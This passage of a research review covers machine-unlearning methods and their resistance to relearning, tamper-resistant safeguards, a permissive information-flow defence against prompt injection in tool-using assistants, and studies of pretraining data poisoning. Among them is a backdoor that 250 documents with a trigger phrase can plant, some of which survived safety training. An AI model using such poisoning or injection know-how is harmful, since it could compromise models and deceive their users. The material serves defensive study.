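L(θ; *R*) − 0.001 × L((θ + θ_P)/2; *R* ∪ *F*)

The program ignores the second term once the halfway loss exceeds 50, since it could otherwise grow without limit.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT was weaker on that dataset, although it created the largest barrier. Its distance from the original model was fairly small. It resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100.

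The team gives exact figures for Weight Distortion and Catastrophic Forgetting on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table shows accuracy before and after the final fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forgotten images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 93.8% → 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% → 99.3% | 92.5% → 93.4% |
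| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 84.5% → 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% → 61.4% | 86.3% → 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 86.0% → 89.6% |

Weight Distortion's main advantage is speed. It needed only one epoch, whereas Catastrophic Forgetting needed the full 100, which took about two and a half hours, hardly less than retraining. When both ran for 100 epochs, accuracy on the forgotten images was about eight points lower with Weight Distortion, but test accuracy was also about three points lower. Neither method matched the retrained model, so the forgotten images probably still had some influence after either method.

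Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and the most resistant methods in their main comparison had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg may also need careful tuning. They report that it became susceptible to relearning when they applied it to a ResNet-34 with the same settings, and they attribute this to the settings. But they also list it among the highly robust methods in the same experiment, so it is unclear how well it worked on the larger network.

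They also tested Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which other researchers had designed to protect unlearned language models against further training. TAR simulates such attacks during training and trains the model to resist them. The team applied it to models already unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or Weight Distortion. It took about nine hours and made none of them more resistant. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT, used in the same way, made the SCRUB and Circuit Breakers models much more resistant. The team had adapted TAR to a different kind of network, so these results are little evidence of how well it works on language models.

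### Does distance cause the resistance?

There is some evidence that it does. After observing a correlation, the team tested it by deliberately pushing models away from their original weights, which made the models more resistant. Weight Dist Reg increased resistance even in models that SCRUB had left vulnerable.

But distance from the original model can't by itself show that the forgotten images' influence is gone. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the positions of many weights but not what the network computes. Shuffling thousands of neurons this way could move a SCRUB model far from the original. Standard training treats the neurons in a layer alike, so the shuffled model would relearn the images just as fast. There would usually be a barrier between the shuffled model and the original too, because averaging them would mix unrelated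 neurons. A developer could therefore pass both of the team's diagnostics without removing any of the images' influence.

A more likely explanation is that certain kinds of large changes destroy what the network has memorised, and training on the retain set restores only what the network can learn from those images. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg do nothing with the forget set except leave it out of training. They disturb everything the network has learned and then repair most of it, which is something like a partial retraining. This would also explain why they lower test accuracy.

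Changing the weights without changing the predictions can still help privacy. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model. If the two are close, the difference between their weights reveals a lot about the deleted examples. WARP moves the weights while keeping predictions on the retained data nearly unchanged and reducing the forgotten examples' effect on the weights. The team scored membership inference attacks by their chance of ranking a forgotten example above one the model never saw, where 0.5 is guessing. For SCRUB, an attacker with both models scored 0.700 without WARP and 0.657 with it. Maheri and colleagues leave the reversal of unlearning to future work, so their results don't show whether moving the weights this way would also slow relearning.

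Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, tested something much closer to Weight Distortion. At every step, their method keeps a fraction α of each weight and fills in the rest with fresh noise ε, while also training on the retain set:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)ε

The researchers measured resistance to relearning by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten data and adding up the gap between its current and final error at each step. A higher total means slower relearning. Image classifiers unlearned with the noisy method relearned the data slowly and stayed close to the retrained model's accuracy.

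The result did not hold for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method cut the rate of nude images from 41% to 22%, but the total fell from 538 to 524, so the model relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo suggest the cause was Adam, a training procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent. But Siddiqui and colleagues also used Adam, at least for the original training, so Adam may not be the whole explanation.

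The shape of the loss around a model may also matter. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) looked for smooth curves between pairs of unlearned models and averaged several models along a curve. In a language-model test, the averaged model resisted relearning better than one from the standard method. They attribute this to a smoother loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights have less effect on the loss. They also found that models on the same smooth curve can differ greatly in how much they leak about the forgotten data, so two connected models have not necessarily forgotten equally well.

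### Other ways to look for remaining influence

Later researchers have mostly accepted that low accuracy on the forget set proves little, but they disagree about what to measure instead. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) cite the relearning result and examine a network's internal representations. They unlearned 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a ResNet-50. An existing method, DELETE, reduced accuracy on those classes to about 1%, but the network's internal representations still scored 97 out of 100 for similarity to the original model's. Their own method, which applies unlearning at several layers, reduced the score to 39.

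However, the retrained model scored 86, so a lower score is not necessarily better. Lee and colleagues also measured how much information about the forgotten classes remains in the layers, on a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. Their method scored 0.05 and DELETE scored 0.73. This comparison is better evidence because it uses retraining as the standard. Their method's test accuracy on the remaining classes was about four points lower than the retrained model's.

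Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, argue that evaluators should examine models whose weights are close to the unlearned model's, as well as the unlearned model itself. In a CIFAR-10 test, they changed the weights by an L2 distance of at most 0.4 to try to recover accuracy on the forgotten class. Models unlearned with influence functions or by raising the loss differed clearly from the retrained model, while fine-tuned models did not. The forgotten images had been altered to make them hard to learn from, which may be why fine-tuning did better here than in the experiments with atypical airplanes. For some methods that add controlled noise, Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such small weight changes can recover. Testing nearby models avoids the problem with shuffled neurons because it doesn't depend on how far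 the unlearned model has moved from the original.

Retraining is still an important comparison even when an attacker has no data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to recover a forgotten class using only the unlearned model. They fed random numbers into its last layer in place of real image features. They used the layer's confident predictions as labels and labelled the least confident inputs as the forgotten class. They then trained only the last layer on these inputs and tested the model on real images.

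Several unlearning methods failed this test because the model recognised the forgotten class again and stayed accurate on the others. But a network that has never seen a class may also have learned features that help to recognise it, just as someone who knows horses and donkeys can quickly learn to spot a mule. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on retrained models. Only some of the unlearning methods left the class easier to recover than retraining did.

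## How do these findings bear on the safety of language models?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Poisoning and unwanted knowledge are concerns for language models too, but the pretraining set can have thousands of times as many examples as CIFAR-10, its documents have no labels, and the model trains on most of them only about once.

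### The Foundational Challenges agenda

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the concerns of Krueger's group and many outside collaborators. Usman Anwar of Cambridge led the work, and Krueger is the last of its 42 authors. Siddiqui is not one of them. The paper describes 18 challenges: seven in the scientific understanding of language models, six in the methods for developing and deploying them, and five that also involve society, such as misuse and regulation. It also lists more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation.

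Several of the challenges concern training data. Developers lack good tools for auditing such large datasets, and simple filters miss harmful text because harm often depends on context. Anwar and colleagues cite MAP-D as evidence that training dynamics can identify any type of data for which a researcher has a few examples. They note that it covers only images and that its use on language-model data remains an open question.

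They also doubt that fine-tuning removes what a model learned in pretraining. Several studies suggest that it changes behaviour only superficially, since a little more training or a well-chosen prompt can restore a seemingly lost ability. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights stay in the same region during fine-tuning as they were in after pretraining. This fits what Siddiqui's team found when they measured how far unlearning had moved the weights of their image classifiers. Anwar and colleagues caution that the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from vision models and smaller language models. Developers can also only use fine-tuning to target abilities they know about, so a hidden backdoor may remain.

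In 2024 they thought an attacker could probably poison pretraining data, but the cost of pretraining had kept researchers from testing this properly. They knew of no method that could reliably detect and remove backdoors. They suggested that developers plant harmless "poison" in their own data and check whether the model learns it.

An attacker may not need to show the model examples of the bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which some training documents stated that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When prompted to play Pangolin, the model wrote in German. A document that only describes a behaviour could look ordinary, so a filter might miss it.

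Krueger also advised *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models weigh their training data. The team, which thanks Siddiqui for discussions and feedback, fine-tuned models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with one of the tags agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data. When the team then fine-tuned the models on new definitions, the models made more use of those with the reliable tag. This shows that a document's influence can depend on what the model has already learned about similar sources, which makes it harder to judge documents one at a time. Because the tags were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how much a model favours, say, an encyclopedia over a forum.

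### Siddiqui's own work on language models

Two of Siddiqui's language-model papers are more about how the models work than about their safety. In *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (2024), he and his colleagues removed parts of trained models so they would take less computing power to run. They could remove up to a third of Mistral 7B's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But choosing which parts to remove by their importance to one task could make the model worse at another.

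In a 2025 paper for the conference COLING, Siddiqui and others tested how well language models infer a function, a rule that links inputs to outputs. They used a Bayesian framework to separate a model's prior knowledge from what it learns from the data it is given. The models were fairly weak at finding patterns in raw data and much better at using prior knowledge of the subject.

Siddiqui's third paper, *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024), bears more directly on security. It is about assistants that search the web, read email and use other software. A malicious web page can change what such an assistant does, and a confidential document can leak into a message to an outsider. The team, mostly from Microsoft, wanted protection that would still work even if an attack fooled the model.

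Siddiqui and his colleagues start from an old idea in computer security, in which every document has a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", or "secret" or "general". The usual rule gives an output the strictest label of any input. If an assistant reads nine trusted pages and one untrusted page, its answer counts as untrusted, even if it didn't use the untrusted page. The system may then refuse to pass the answer to a tool that accepts only trusted data. After a few such steps, almost everything has the strictest label, a problem known as label creep.

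Their method keeps only the labels of documents that influenced the answer:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The system takes a less strict label, sets aside every document that the label doesn't allow, and computes how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from the rest.
3. If the answer is nearly as likely as before, the system accepts the less strict label.
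4. The model answers again using only the allowed documents, and the system returns the new answer with the new label.

"Nearly as likely" has an exact meaning. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

PP = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

and the system accepts the new label if

PP(allowed documents) − PP(all documents) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Suppose every token of an answer has a probability of 0.50 with all the documents and 0.48 without the untrusted page. The perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.08, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the team used for assistants. If the probability fell to 0.10, the perplexity would be 10 and the answer would stay untrusted.

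The last step provides the security, because the model writes the final answer without seeing any page that was classified as irrelevant. An attacker might trick the system into classifying an untrusted page that way, which can make the answer worse but can't let untrusted text into it, provided the original labels are correct. The choice of label still depends on all the documents, so someone who sees whether an answer was labeled "general" might learn whether the secret documents mattered. That reveals some information, though much less than the documents themselves would.

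Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 70 billion. They compared it with introspection, which means asking the model which documents it used.

| Test | What the team measured | Method, 7B and 70B | Introspection, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records | Found exactly the right set of labels | 85.9%, 85.9% | 1.6%, 12.7% |
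| News articles | Improved the label where possible | 56.7%, 39.3% | – |
| Assistant conversations | Improved the label where possible | 85%, 95% | 45%, 80% |

The first test was hard because each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, which allows about 16,000 combinations. The result for assistants is less solid because it rests on only 20 conversations, which the team wrote by hand. With the larger model, the method beat introspection by 19 to 16. The better reason to prefer the method is probably that introspection offers no guarantee. On the news articles, when the smaller model relaxed the label, it went too far about 23% of the time. Those answers would still be safe, but they might leave out something that only the untrusted article contained.

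The number of extra model runs is small with two labels but can grow exponentially with many. An attacker can also add distracting text so that the label never improves, which makes the assistant less useful. Label creep is still an active problem. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a Columbia University project, also tries to replace coarse labels with a measure of how strongly each piece of input affects the output.

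Siddiqui's work on unlearning also compares a model's behaviour with and without some of its data. The comparison is much easier for a document in the prompt than for one in the training set, because it requires only running the model again rather than retraining it.

### Could training dynamics reveal poisoned documents?

A year after the agenda appeared, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the expensive experiment it had called for. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers do, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in it. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

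The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the data. They found the same when fine-tuning a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

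Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Two studies from 2024 found backdoors that survived safety training. Zhang and others planted theirs during pretraining, including one that also produced gibberish, but their models had at most 7 billion weights and the larger ones weren't trained on more text. Hubinger and others did not plant theirs during pretraining. Souly and colleagues therefore show how easily an attacker can plant a simple backdoor, but not that it would still work in a finished product.

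Such small numbers of poisoned documents are less of a problem for a defender than they seem. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set had some 155 million documents. Suppose a detector matched the worst figures that Gao and colleagues report for Telltale, catching 95.52% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagging 0.61% of clean ones. It would flag about 940,000 clean documents, too many for people to check, but a developer could delete every flagged document and lose less than 1% of the data. About 11 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain, and an attacker would have to plant about 5,600 to get 250 through.

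That calculation assumes that the detector works as well on pretraining data, and there are good reasons to doubt it. MAP-D, BaDLoss and Telltale all need an example's loss at many points in training. If the model trains on each document only once, ordinary training gives one loss per document. A developer could save ten copies of the model during training and compute the loss of every document on each copy. But computing a document's loss takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so this would take over three times as much computation as the training run.

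Training a smaller model, with 600 million weights, on all of the 13-billion-weight model's data and scoring every document on ten saved copies of the smaller model would take about a fifth of the compute used in the original run. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents in small and large models. This gives some reason to think that a small model could stand in for a large one, though they did not test detection.

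Loss also means something different for text than for images. An image classifier has one loss for each picture, and a wrong label usually raises it. A document's loss is an average over hundreds of predictions, so a few harmful sentences may barely affect it. The gibberish in this experiment is an exception, because random tokens are almost impossible to predict. A simple search for text with a very high loss would probably find it without learning curves, but a backdoor made of fluent, plausible text would be much harder to find.

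Trajectory methods may suit fine-tuning data better. These datasets are far smaller, so a developer could make several passes through them just to record the losses. Each example also pairs a request with a desired response, which works somewhat like a label.

### Unlearning compared with filtering

The case for unlearning in language models is strongest when developers publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR for this situation. They first apply an ordinary safeguard. At each later step, the program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model, then changes the original so that the attacked copy does badly. It minimises

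λ₁ × L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights. The first loss is low when the attacked copy remains uncertain about the forbidden subject, and the second is low when the model keeps its other abilities.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. The questions serve as a stand-in for the most dangerous details, which WMDP leaves out. The table gives the biology results, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks. Guessing would score 25%. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

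| Method | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

These results were impressive, but TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by 12.6 percentage points here and by 10.6 on average over biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less effective against some kinds of fine-tuning unlike those in the simulation. When they used TAR to protect a model's refusals, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

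TAR performed poorly in later tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their experiments because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate. They cite two other groups who found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Siddiqui's team also had no success with TAR on image classifiers, although they had to adapt it. The attacks in the original TAR work usually lasted 500 steps, and a defence trained against simulated attacks may mostly learn to stop attacks that resemble them.

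O'Brien and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the dangerous material before training. Their program first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents. A stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left.

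The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

A filtered model is comparable to the retrained model in Siddiqui's unlearning experiments, because neither ever trained on the unwanted data. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of the methods that had failed in Siddiqui's tests, but did not change the filtered models' scores. In both studies, harmless training brought back what an unlearning method had only suppressed. This is the best evidence that Siddiqui's main finding about unlearning carries over to language models, at least for Circuit Breakers.

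Developers must choose which subject to filter out before training, so filtering can't fix a finished model. It is also unlikely to catch poisoned documents that contain none of the listed words. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers helped with this, but no combination the team tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

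The comparison with image classifiers is weakest when it comes to what a model knows. Siddiqui's team could list the 500 airplane pictures they wanted the network to forget and measure its accuracy on them. But a fact about viruses may appear in thousands of documents, so there is no exact list to remove. Tests of such knowledge are also rough. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models still did better on multiple choice than on the added test, where they scored at chance level. Training models on false information about dangerous biology also often raised their scores. The team suspects this made the models better at guessing, since false documents should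 not teach correct facts.
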